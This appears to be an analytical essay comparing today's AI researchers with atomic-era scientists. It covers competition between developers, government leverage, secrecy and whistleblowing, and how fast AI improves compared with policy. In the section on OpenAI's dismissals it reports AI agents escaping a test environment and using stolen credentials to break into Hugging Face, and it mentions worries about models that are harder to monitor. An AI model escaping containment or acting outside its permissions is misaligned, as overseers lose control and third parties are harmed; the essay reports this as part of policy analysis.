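The conclusion doesn't follow without the claim that others will soon do the same thing, which people often leave out. Several companies can make a product and still depend on one of them if the rest are years behind. In AI, the measured lags are evidence that the rest are months behind. Whether that is soon enough depends on what the time is for. Three months could be plenty for repairing a security flaw, but Lifland (2026), who writes for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, thinks that making the risks very small would take many years of slowdown (*Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*).

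Measured lags may also exaggerate how quickly others would catch up if the leading developers stopped. If Chinese companies train on the outputs of American models, their own progress would slow somewhat when the Americans stopped. A company three months behind a leader that is still advancing might need much longer than three months to make the same progress alone.

It is also dangerous for companies to argue that others would take their place if they stopped. Each can cite the others as its reason to continue, and if they all do, the claim comes true partly because everyone believes it. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, wrote that not building AI either denies people its benefits or leaves it to authoritarian powers. That may be correct, but it is also convenient for him to believe, since he runs an AI company.

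Amodei argues that one company's good practices can still help because they spread to its competitors, a process he calls a race to the top. When a recruit chooses Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks that person to tell the companies they turned down. After a few such conversations, he says, the other companies almost always become more interested in the practice. If he is right, a recruit's choice can influence more than one employer, but the only evidence he offers is his own experience. This also seems more likely to work for practices that are easy to copy than for slowing down, which would put a company behind its competitors.

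Many researchers have concluded that they need someone who can bind all the companies. In *Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 statement, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies wrote that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace of automated AI research. The atomic-era scientists also appealed to their government, but it already owned the programme they were worried about.

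### Anthropic's six-week delay

On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training its next model, by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company wanted time to better secure its model weights and improve the model's alignment. He called the delay "very substantial" for an industry where competitors are so close.

In the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress, a 42-day pause at a leading company delays the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, or about 5% to 7% of the pause's length. Lifland, who reports the estimate, thinks it is slightly too low.

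This fits the argument from the lack of a monopoly, but it is not a clean test of it. While other companies keep training during those six weeks, Anthropic also keeps doing research, which Lifland mentions when he explains why the delay matters less than it might. Even a company with no competitors would lose less than six weeks if its researchers kept working and only the training run waited.

The same model gives larger effects for a different kind of restraint. Amodei has proposed a law under which companies would wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one, and Anthropic is trying a 14-day version. Lifland modelled both waiting periods. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) also covers both, using the project's model to estimate how long they would delay superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability).

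| Restraint | Milestone | Modelled delay |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week postponement of one training run | Dangerous capabilities | 2 to 3 days |
| 14-day wait for each new model | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks |
| 14-day wait for each new model | Superintelligence | 37 days |
| 60-day wait for each new model | Superintelligence | 126 days |
| 60- to 90-day wait for each new model | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months |

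A 14-day wait does more than a single 42-day postponement because it applies to every new model. The two sets of results come from the same underlying model, so their rough agreement doesn't confirm either. Lifland also stresses that his figures for the longer wait are very uncertain.

Gould and Bostock explain that even a 60-day wait has a limited effect because the company can continue its research with its own previous model, which is only slightly worse. A state monopoly would face the same problem, so the lack of a monopoly can't fully explain why slowing AI is hard.

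These figures don't measure what Anthropic gains from the extra time. If better security stops someone from stealing the weights, the postponement could matter far more than two or three days suggests. But the example shows that a researcher who persuades even the head of a leading company might do little to slow AI progress.

### What governments can still do

A government can have power over AI companies without having a monopoly on AI. It can license, inspect and refuse to buy from companies, and it can restrict exports. A single law can bind every company in its territory. A researcher who persuades a government might therefore achieve more than one who persuades an employer. Events in 2026 give some idea of how the US government uses this power.

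Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The contract forbade using Anthropic's model, Claude, for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Challenge to Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Label* (2026), which follows the dispute through the court's opinion, reports that Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February and gave the company three days to accept the new language. Anthropic refused on the 26th.

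On 3 March Hegseth formally determined that using Claude in the department's systems was a significant supply chain risk. Three days later the department ordered Claude's removal within 180 days. The government relied on two legal powers, so Anthropic sued in two courts. *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026) reports that in August a federal judge in California found one designation unlawful because the Pentagon had punished the company for criticizing its views on AI. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the other designation, made under a 2018 law on the security of government purchasing. The majority held that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop the department from doing permitted national security work. Anthropic said that it disagreed and was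 considering further review.

The government won the right to exclude Claude from its own systems and from contractors' work for the Pentagon, but Anthropic kept its terms and stayed in business. The contract was small compared with Anthropic's other revenue. The exclusion from contractors' work must have raised the cost to the company, but it still went public eight weeks after the ruling.

Anthropic's refusal kept Claude out of uses the company objected to, but the Pentagon could look for another supplier with fewer conditions. The lack of a monopoly gave Anthropic the freedom to refuse and also made the refusal less effective. The government also used its power here to make a company loosen its restrictions, so researchers who want the state to slow AI down can't assume that a stronger state would want the same thing.

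Four days after the ruling, on 29 September, President Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip designer Nvidia. Companies that train frontier models should have four layers of checks:

- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment, including any attempt to hack other systems
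- an internal team that makes sure those controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from everyone else

The accord is voluntary and not legally binding, although its text says that laws might eventually make sense. Trump called it "morally binding". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes it as a formal version of self-regulation. Amodei told reporters it was only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks presented it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility.

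A president can evidently bring most of the leading American developers together, which makes coordination at home look easier than the number of companies suggests. But nobody can enforce what they signed. Neither Amazon nor any Chinese company signed, so the makers of both the best American and the best Chinese open-weight models were not included. The government had the power to do more but chose not to use it, so a researcher would have to change the government's mind before that power could help.

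### Proposals for a government project

The government could also try to regain the decision-making role it had in 1946. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually defined as AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. The same year Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted that the core American research team would move to a secure site between late 2026 and 2028.

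The closest thing so far is the Genesis Mission, which the White House announced in November 2025. Clare Zhang (2026) reports in *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* that the Department of Energy leads the mission, which aims to use AI to double scientific productivity within a decade. Its head, Darío Gil, has had to rebut reports that his office was diverting other research money to it.

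The order that created Trump's AI mission compares it to the Manhattan Project. Zhang Zhipeng (2025), in *Likening Trump’s AI mission to the Manhattan Project is sadly mistaken*, objects that the state owned the wartime project but relies on resources others own in this one. The order directs the energy secretary to secure access to proprietary data and seek resources from industry, and it repeats the phrase "subject to available appropriations" six times. Zhang is wrong that the government hired the scientists, most of whom worked for universities and contractors, but his point about ownership holds. The comparison is a little unfair to the mission, though, because its purpose is to apply AI to science, which the government can do well with models it doesn't own.

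Whether a real government takeover is likely depends on what kind of technology advanced AI turns out to be. Governments buy most military technology from industries that also serve civilians, with nuclear weapons the exception. They can keep a bomber's design secret without owning the steel or electricity used to build it. If a general model becomes a weapon only after the military adds its own data and software, the government can protect those additions and leave the model to private companies. If the model itself can design weapons or break into foreign networks, the case for taking control is much stronger. By 2026, models could find serious software flaws without much help, which makes the comparison with electricity less convincing than it was in 2024.

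In *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, Chessen and Martell (2025) argue that such a project would also be unwise. They write that secret, military development would concentrate power and make the public distrust AI, and that it could start a race with China that the United States might lose, because China builds power stations and data centres quickly. They prefer a public, civilian programme aimed at many uses, modelled on Apollo. The Manhattan Project and Apollo each cost about 0.4% of American GDP a year, a share equal to about $100 billion today. Their alternative would spread AI through the economy and fund safety research, but it would leave the private developers in place, so it wouldn't produce a single decision-maker.

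A secret project would create a state monopoly on AI, at least within the United States. The old lesson about access would then apply much better, and a researcher inside the project might have the kind of influence that people attribute to the physicists. But China would remain outside it, as the Soviet Union was outside the American programme in 1949, and with a lead of only months, the project might never have sole possession of the technology, even briefly. Lifland concludes from the short lead that any long slowdown probably needs an agreement with China. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate that agreement. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, and would seek cooperation with China on safety while keeping the export controls. They disagree about how much time safety requires, but neither plan could work by persuading only one government.

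## Security clearances, company secrecy and the freedom to speak

Researchers can persuade a government or an employer only if they are free to say what they know. Atomic-era scientists needed a security clearance to do weapons work, and the clearance came with a duty to keep quiet. Most AI researchers work without a clearance but sign a confidentiality agreement with their employer.

### How nuclear clearances worked

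The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 created a separate category for nuclear secrets, called Restricted Data. The 1954 act defines it as all data about the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of fissionable material, or the use of that material to produce energy, except data the Atomic Energy Commission has released. Restricted Data is secret from its creation, whoever produces it, whereas other government information becomes secret when an official classifies it. A chemist who worked out a better way to enrich uranium in a private laboratory therefore could not lawfully publish it without permission.

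A laboratory that wanted to give a physicist access to classified information had to ask the Atomic Energy Commission for a clearance. Investigators, at first always from the FBI, looked into the physicist's character, associations and loyalty. The commission then judged whether granting access would endanger national security. Even a cleared physicist was supposed to see only what the job required, a rule known as need to know.

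The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 set penalties according to intent. Someone who passed on Restricted Data to harm the United States or help a foreign country could be sentenced to life in prison or, until Congress removed the death penalty in 1969, to death. If the person only had reason to believe the information would have that effect, the maximum was ten years in prison. A cleared worker who told an unauthorized friend, with no foreign country involved, risked a fine of $2,500.

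The official purpose of clearances was to keep secrets, but they also determined who could advise the government, because nobody can advise on plans they aren't allowed to read. Officials could punish dissent by revoking a clearance. Clearances also lent authority to the people who held them, who could hint that critics would change their minds if they saw the files.

### The Oppenheimer hearing

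J. Robert Oppenheimer directed Los Alamos during the war and then chaired the Atomic Energy Commission's main committee of scientific advisers until 1952. In October 1949 the committee advised against a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb, and President Truman overruled it three months later.

In November 1953 William Borden, a former congressional aide, wrote to the FBI that Oppenheimer was probably a Soviet agent. President Eisenhower ordered officials to keep secrets from Oppenheimer while they investigated. In December the Atomic Energy Commission suspended his clearance and sent him a letter with 24 charges. Nearly all concerned his ties to Communists, most of which the commission had known about when it cleared him in 1947. The last charge was that he had opposed the hydrogen bomb, even after Truman decided to develop it.

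A three-member board heard the case over four weeks in April and May 1954. Oppenheimer's lawyer had no clearance and couldn't read the secret files that the commission's lawyer used against his client. The FBI also listened to Oppenheimer's conversations with his lawyers and passed on what it heard.

The board voted two to one against reinstating Oppenheimer's clearance. All three members thought he was loyal, and the majority credited him with an "unusual ability to keep to himself vital secrets". If so, the need to protect secrets gave little reason to exclude him. The majority objected partly to his associations and lack of candour, and partly to his conduct over the hydrogen bomb, which they found disturbing enough to doubt whether he should take part in future defence work.

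On 29 June the commissioners upheld the result by four votes to one. They left the hydrogen bomb out of their reasons and cited defects of character, including lies Oppenheimer had told security officers in 1943 about a friend who had approached him on behalf of the Soviet Union. Henry Smyth, the only physicist among the commissioners, dissented.

Oppenheimer's contract as a consultant was due to expire the next day. The physicist Isidor Rabi, who had succeeded him as chair of the advisory committee, had told the board that the proceeding was unnecessary because the commission could just stop consulting Oppenheimer if it didn't want his advice. This is the best reason to think the hearing was partly a punishment. Officials who only wanted a different adviser could have let the contract run out without questioning him about his private life for days.

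The hearing ended Oppenheimer's career as a government adviser, though he kept his post as director of the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, which the commission didn't control. It did not silence every physicist who agreed with him. Hans Bethe, who had also opposed the hydrogen bomb and testified on Oppenheimer's behalf, went on advising presidents. There is no way to know how many others kept quiet because of what happened to Oppenheimer.

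In December 2022, 55 years after J. Robert Oppenheimer's death, Energy Secretary Jennifer Granholm vacated the 1954 decision to revoke his security clearance. She found that the Atomic Energy Commission had followed a flawed process that broke its own rules, but she did not decide whether he should have had a clearance.

### Confidentiality and non-disparagement agreements

An AI company's confidentiality agreement is a private contract, so the company can dismiss or sue an employee who breaks it but can't send them to prison. Companies have copied other parts of the nuclear system more closely, including the need-to-know rule. The Financial Times reported in 2025 that OpenAI staff working on one secret model had to check that a colleague was part of the project before discussing it in a shared office.

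A non-disparagement agreement forbids criticism even when the criticism contains no secrets. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to disparage the company, and its documents allowed it to take back vested equity from those who refused. After the journalist Kelsey Piper reported this, the chief executive, Sam Altman, apologized, and the company dropped the terms and released former employees from their promises. OpenAI said it had never taken back anyone's equity.

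Such a clause would make speaking out much more expensive. Marta, the hypothetical researcher who forfeited $2.79 million by resigning, kept the vested half of her grant, worth the same amount. Under terms like OpenAI's, she would have had to promise silence or risk losing that half too, bringing her potential loss to almost $5.6 million. A physicist who left Los Alamos had to keep secrets for life but was free to say that the laboratory was badly run.

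Current and former researchers at OpenAI and Google DeepMind objected to these practices in a June 2024 letter, quoted in Daring Fireball's *Open Letter From AI Researchers* (2024). They wrote that AI companies know a great deal about the risks of their systems but have only weak obligations to tell governments about them. They thought that employees were among the few people who could hold the companies to account, but that broad confidentiality agreements hindered them. They asked companies to drop non-disparagement terms and let staff raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organization. If those channels failed, they wanted employees to be able to go public without retaliation.

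### OpenAI's dismissals in October 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that a group of its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. The company asked METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, to investigate independently, and METR published a detailed report in late August. On 9 September Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) released a letter asking why OpenAI had supplied data for only a limited period, and whether it had refused any request from METR or Redwood, another outside group. Three days later Altman publicly promised to give independent evaluators ongoing access like that of employees.

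By 1 October the company had fired three members of its safety staff. Tomek Korbak had been METR's technical contact during the investigation, and Mikita Balesni had also worked on it. Jasmine Wang was a programme manager. According to the first reports, from The Wall Street Journal, they had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside safety organization (relayed in Sinkewicz, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information*).

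OpenAI has explained the firings in general terms. It told Forlini (*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026) that it had found a pattern of misconduct, with several clear violations of its rules on handling information. It didn't link the firings to METR or to the Hugging Face incident. In a public statement quoted in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (ABC News, 2026), it called the matter a "breach of trust" and said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

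The three former employees gave more detail in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies. Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, deny leaking a story to the press about a new model design that would be harder to monitor. They say the story actually damaged their own work, which aimed to get companies to agree on limits to such designs. Each of them also answers a separate accusation:

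- Korbak says OpenAI told him, verbally and not in writing, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. Talking to METR was his job, he says, and he tried to follow the policies as they stood.
- Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep AI models monitorable. He says that board members and senior executives knew about this, that he checked in with his managers and that he removed sensitive details before sharing documents.
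- Wang says OpenAI accused her of reading an executive's email. She had been given access for recruiting and had asked the IT department to remove it, which it failed to do. When she opened a sensitive message by accident, she says, she told the executive within minutes.

Both accounts could be largely true. Korbak and colleagues write that the investigation was unprecedented and that internal policies "were being developed in real time". An employee could then have shared something in good faith while a manager sincerely believed it broke a rule. Only OpenAI knows the full evidence, and it has a legal reason to say little about former staff as well as an interest in avoiding embarrassment. The three have an interest in defending their reputations. Their most useful request is that OpenAI clearly explain how employees may work with outside safety groups, since that would help whichever account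 is right.

In an earlier case of this kind, Leopold Aschenbrenner, the former OpenAI researcher who predicted a government AI project, said the company fired him in 2024 over a safety and security document he had shared with outside researchers for comment. OpenAI disputed his account of the reasons. thezvi covers the dispute in *OpenAI #8* and notes that the details came from Aschenbrenner.

Oppenheimer got written charges, four weeks of testimony and a published decision with a dissent, while Korbak was given a verbal explanation and walked out by a security guard who took his badge. OpenAI probably didn't have to do more, because employers in California can usually dismiss people without giving a reason. But the dismissals did less damage to the three employees' careers than losing a clearance would have, since they can still work for a competitor or advise a government. Granholm could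 review the process 68 years later because Oppenheimer's hearing left a long record, but nobody could do the same for a dismissal that left no public record.

The dismissals may discourage other staff from speaking, even if OpenAI had good reasons for them. Employees who can't tell which conduct led to the firings have to guess what is allowed, and the cautious choice is to talk less to outsiders. That would make auditors' work harder, however much formal access the company gives them.

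### The alleged recording attempt and the vetting of staff

Companies also have good reasons for secrecy. On 30 September 2026 OpenAI staff found an encrypted audio recorder, wrapped in toilet paper, plugged into the back of a television in a San Francisco conference room. Executives used the room to discuss unpublished research, company strategy and dealings with the government. The US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026) announced the arrest of an engineer who had joined the company in July 2025 and was not authorized to attend meetings there.

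Prosecutors say the engineer was often in contact with a member of the Saudi royal family, who repeatedly tried to recruit him to an AI venture. ABC News' *Ex-OpenAI worker accused of bugging conference room* (2026) reports that, according to prosecutors, he told this person he wouldn't leave OpenAI until his stock had vested. If the allegations are true, equity helped keep him at a company he was harming. Prosecutors have not said what he wanted the recordings for. His lawyers say that he has lived in the United States for 15 years and was about to become a citizen, and that more than two weeks before the alleged installation he had booked a family trip to Saudi Arabia for his paternity leave. As of 19 October, the case had not gone to trial.

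The charge is intercepting oral communications, which carries up to five years in prison. Under the nuclear system, trying to acquire Restricted Data for a foreign country is a serious crime in itself. OpenAI's plans are valuable, but they are not classified, so prosecutors have to rely on laws that would apply at any company. (A federal law against stealing trade secrets for a foreign government allows up to 15 years, but they had not charged him under it.)

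Researchers quoted in *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI's insider threat problem* (DiMolfetta and Croxton, 2026) want AI companies to control employees' access to sensitive information more tightly. Vetting employees is harder. A company can check references and criminal records, but it can't search intelligence files as a government investigator can. Federal law also bars most employers from rejecting citizens, refugees and many permanent residents over their citizenship status, unless a law or government contract requires it. Export rules treat sharing controlled technology with a foreign employee as an export to that person's country, but they exempt permanent residents. The engineer accused in the bugging case had been a permanent resident since 2020.

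The nuclear system vetted people much more thoroughly than AI companies do and still missed spies. Klaus Fuchs, a German refugee who had become a British citizen, came to Los Alamos with the British team after British security had approved him, and he gave the Soviet Union the design of the plutonium bomb. Theodore Hall, who gave it similar information, was born in New York. The Manhattan Project could not have excluded foreigners, because it depended on Fermi, Bethe and many other immigrants. AI companies depend on immigrants too, so a rule that only citizens could work on frontier models would exclude many of their best people and wouldn't stop someone like Hall.

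### What whistleblower law protects

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is the main American law written for people who warn about frontier AI. It applies to companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Such a company may not punish certain employees for reporting a danger, and it may not use a contract to stop them. The law protects an employee under these conditions:

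1. The employee's job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents.
2. The employee has reasonable cause to believe either that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken the act.
3. The report goes to California's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager with authority over the employee, or a colleague in a covered job who has the power to investigate or correct the problem.

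A catastrophic risk means that a frontier model could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must arise in certain ways, such as the model helping someone make biological weapons or escaping its developer's control. Companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also offer an anonymous internal reporting channel, publish a safety framework and follow it. An employee who reports that the company is ignoring its framework is therefore protected, even if no disaster is imminent.

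If an employee sues and shows that a protected report contributed to a dismissal, the company has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. That is a strong rule for the people it covers. But it leaves out contractors, and it leaves out an engineer who trains models and happens to notice a danger, unless handling such risks is part of the engineer's job. (Older California law protects employees more broadly, but mainly when they report something illegal, and much of what worries AI researchers is legal.)

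The act also doesn't protect disclosures to journalists, the public or an outside evaluator. If Korbak told METR something that OpenAI's rules forbade, the disclosure would not be protected just because METR was investigating a safety incident. Balesni has a real worry that the whole industry is moving towards models nobody can monitor, but it would be hard to describe this as a specific and substantial danger from one company. An employee who wants protection should report to an official first, and that official must understand the problem well enough to act on it.

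### State secrecy enters AI

Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed in June 2026, brings government classification into the assessment of AI models. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) explains the process. National security officials develop classified tests for advanced hacking abilities, and a model that reaches a secret threshold on these tests becomes a "covered frontier model". The government asks participating developers for up to 30 days' access to such a model before they release it to a first group of "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure.

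The director of the National Security Agency, the American electronic spying agency, sets the standard and decides which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists, which Manhattan Project veterans founded in 1945, objects that nobody outside the agency can catch a mistake. It proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, check the evaluation standards, because they already do secret work and don't take money from AI developers. These centres are closely related to the contractor-run laboratories that built the bomb. They would be independent of OpenAI and Anthropic but not of the Department of Defense, which pays for much of their work.

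The order classifies the government's tests but not the company's model or the methods used to build it, so it doesn't turn AI research into Restricted Data. Developers also take part voluntarily. But a company researcher who wants to know why a model crossed the threshold needs a clearance. If the NSA makes a mistake, researchers without clearances may not find out about it, and cleared researchers who do can't explain it in public. So clearances are starting to determine who can advise on AI as well, at least on hacking.

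In August 2026, Tucker reported in *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors* that many details of the review process remained confidential. Officials increasingly describe company research as a national asset. When the Justice Department announced the arrest at OpenAI, the FBI's director said protecting such research was among the bureau's highest counterintelligence priorities.

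AI companies have recruited former intelligence officials. General Paul Nakasone, who led the NSA until early 2024, joined OpenAI's board that June. In 2025 Anthropic appointed David Cohen, a former deputy director of the CIA, to a council that advises it on national security. These officials can give companies much-needed help defending against foreign spies, but they may also know things they can't tell the researchers whose work they oversee.

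### Could the government classify private AI research?

Congress could try to copy the 1946 act and make dangerous AI research secret from its creation. In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) think nuclear law offers a reasonable precedent, but they expect the First Amendment's protection of speech to be the main obstacle. A law that forbids researchers to publish is a prior restraint, a government action that stops speech before it happens. Courts presume that prior restraints are unconstitutional, and to overcome that presumption the government has to show that publication would cause direct, immediate and irreparable harm.

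That would be hard to show for most AI papers, because experts disagree about the danger and the harm usually depends on what somebody builds later. Mark and Scher expect firm protection for academic research and perhaps weaker protection for commercial research. Scher works at MIRI, the nonprofit that published Grace's study of Szilard, and both authors want the government to restrict dangerous AI. That makes their doubts more persuasive than an AI company's would be.

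The nuclear precedent also left the law unsettled. In 1979 a federal judge stopped *The Progressive*, a magazine, from publishing an article on how the hydrogen bomb works. Its author, Howard Morland, had no clearance and had pieced the design together from unclassified sources. The government dropped the case six months later, after a newspaper printed a letter containing similar information, and no higher court ever decided whether Congress can make a private citizen's own ideas secret. That power would be even more doubtful for a paper on training language models.

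In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein, then a graduate student, challenged a rule that required a licence to publish his encryption program, and a district court agreed that software can be protected speech. The case set no binding national precedent. Mark and Scher infer from it and later cases that the Constitution probably protects the algorithms in an AI model but not its weights, which instruct a machine instead of communicating with a person. The government could therefore find it easier to stop a company from releasing a model than to stop a scientist from explaining how to make one. It would still need Congress to pass a law, because agencies can't claim such a large power on their own.

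The First Amendment restricts only the government, so OpenAI can forbid its staff to publish a result that Congress might have no power to suppress. The government can also have people agree to secrecy, as it does with everyone who accepts a clearance. A voluntary scheme like Executive Order 14409 avoids most of the constitutional problem, so secrecy in AI is more likely to grow through contracts than through a new category of Restricted Data.

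### What secrecy costs, and how much it protects

Ord's estimate that key ideas would leak within two years, even under tight security, rests on Soviet espionage against the Manhattan Project. Los Alamos was on a remote mesa, and the army censored its mail and guarded its gates. Fuchs still handed over a detailed description of the plutonium bomb in June 1945, the month before its first test.

There are two reasons to hesitate before applying this to every secret. First, although the project leaked to an ally that some of its scientists admired, it hid the bomb from Germany, the enemy it was racing. German physicists held captive in Britain were astonished by the news of Hiroshima. Second, the stolen design didn't give the Soviet Union a bomb straight away. The Soviets still had to find uranium and build reactors, and they didn't test their close copy of the American bomb until August 1949,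 four years after Hiroshima.

AI ideas may leak just as easily, and a rival who steals one still needs chips to use it. But a thief who copies a model's weights has the finished product, and running it takes far fewer chips than training it did. Ord's argument is therefore a good reason not to rely on hiding methods, but it doesn't justify leaving weights unguarded. It also implies that companies should be slow to restrict their safety researchers in order to protect ideas that competitors will probably have within a year or two.

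Haydn Belfield describes a different harm in *Are You Really in a Race?* (2022). He argues that secrecy twice kept people from learning that they weren't in the race they feared. Many Manhattan Project scientists joined because they thought Germany might build the bomb first, but German officials had decided in 1942 not to attempt a full-scale programme. An Allied intelligence mission found strong evidence of this in captured papers in November 1944, but the army told few of the scientists.

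The second case is the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, when many Americans believed the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles. Daniel Ellsberg, who worked on nuclear war plans at the RAND Corporation, a research institute funded by the Air Force, believed this too. In 1961 he learned that the Soviet Union had four such missiles and the United States had about forty. Most of his colleagues lacked the clearance to see the satellite photographs that had settled the question.

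Better information might not have changed as much as Belfield hopes. When Germany surrendered in May 1945, everyone at Los Alamos knew that the race with Germany was over, but nearly all of them kept working. By then they had other reasons to continue, including the war with Japan and the wish to see whether the bomb would work. Still, a scientist who had known in 1944 that the race was over would have had several more months to object.

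AI researchers can check for themselves, at least roughly, whether they are in a race. Anyone can test a Chinese open-weight model on the day it is released, and the measured gap of about three months suggests that this race is real, unlike the one with Germany for the atomic bomb. But if companies keep their best systems private for longer and the government classifies its own comparisons, researchers will again have to rely on what others tell them about how close the competition is.

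## How fast the technology moves compared with policy

Critics of the nuclear analogy often point out that AI changes faster than nuclear technology did. If they are right, a scientist's advice may be out of date before a government acts on it. But "faster" can refer to three different speeds:

- how fast capability improves: the time the best system takes to go from failing at a task to doing it well
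- how fast a capability spreads: the time until other developers have it, or until many people use it
- how fast governments decide: the time from when they take up a question to a binding decision

Advice to governments becomes outdated when a technology improves faster than they make decisions. If the technology also spreads quickly, governments have less time to restrain it while only a few developers have it.

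### The nuclear timeline

The United States tested the first atomic bomb on 16 July 1945, 79 months after the discovery of fission in December 1938. The American government held up the work for almost half of that time. Ord describes three years in which the programme was stuck in a badly run committee with few resources. In 1941 Mark Oliphant, a physicist in the British programme, flew to the United States to ask why nobody had answered a British report on the bomb. He found that Lyman Briggs, who ran the committee, had filed the report without showing it to his scientists. After the government made its major commitment in September 1942, the bomb took another 34 months.

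Nuclear weapons spread more slowly. The first Soviet test came 49 months after the first American one, France had no bomb until 1960, and China had none until 1964.

Agreement between governments took longer still. On 31 October 1958 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union opened talks in Geneva on banning nuclear tests. They signed a treaty 57 months later, on 5 August 1963. It banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water but allowed them underground, where experts disagreed about how well anyone could detect them.

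### Eight months on ARC-AGI-3

ARC Prize, a nonprofit that tests reasoning in AI, announced its third benchmark, ARC-AGI-3, on 25 March 2026. Models play unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions, so they have to explore, work out the goal and plan. Their score depends on how efficiently they play compared with people. Human testers could solve every game, while frontier models scored under 1% that month, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026).

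| Date in 2026 | Model | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Best frontier models | Under 1% | No score |
| July | OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | About three times as high |
| 3 September | OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| 17 November | OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

The setup is the software that connects a model to the game. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize, 2026) explains that the standard setup carries forward only the notes a model selects, while the adapted setup also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories. OpenAI had complained about the standard setup in July. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), it reported running GPT-5.6 Sol with both features turned on. ARC Prize replied that it needs to use the same setup for every company to compare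 them fairly, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*.

The software around the model accounts for less than half of the rise from under 1% to 100%, since scores on the standard setup also rose from under 1% to 70.3%. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored even higher on that setup, at 81.2%.

The capability spread quickly among the leading companies. ARC Prize lists a Google model at 97.46% on 13 October, 40 days after GPT-6 Astra's result, and Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72% on 9 November. Cheaper models were far behind, with Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 at 2.82% in October and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at 5.81%, though the setup may explain some of the gap.

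### Comparing the benchmark with the test ban

The test ban took 57 months to negotiate and the ARC-AGI-3 result took about eight, so seven such advances could have happened one after another during the talks. If an AI treaty took as long, the negotiators would probably end up regulating systems very different from the ones they started with.

The ratio of seven depends heavily on the choice of test and end date, however. GPT-6 Astra had practically finished ARC-AGI-3 by early September, a little over five months after the test's release, which would make the ratio about eleven. The ratio is only about three for the test's predecessor. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) lists OpenAI's o3 at 3.0% in May 2025, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8% on the same test 18 months later.

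A perfect score on one set of games also doesn't establish that a model will do well at other tasks. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, calls the September result impressive but doubts that the model will do as well on open-ended real-world tasks. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, finds that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what its user wanted. A government worried about hacking or biological weapons would need to test for those abilities directly.

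The choice of the test ban matters even more than the choice of benchmark. Other decisions took much less time:

| Decision | Who had to agree | Months | Multiple of eight months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hydrogen bomb, from the scientists' advice to Truman's decision | The president | 3 | 0.4 |
| California's SB 53, from introduction to signature | A state legislature and governor | 9 | 1.1 |
| Atomic Energy Act of 1946, from Hiroshima to signature | Congress and the president | 12 | 1.5 |
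| EU AI Act, from proposal to entry into force | The European Parliament and EU governments | 39 | 4.9 |
| Test ban, from first talks to signature | Three governments, two of them allies | 57 | 7.1 |

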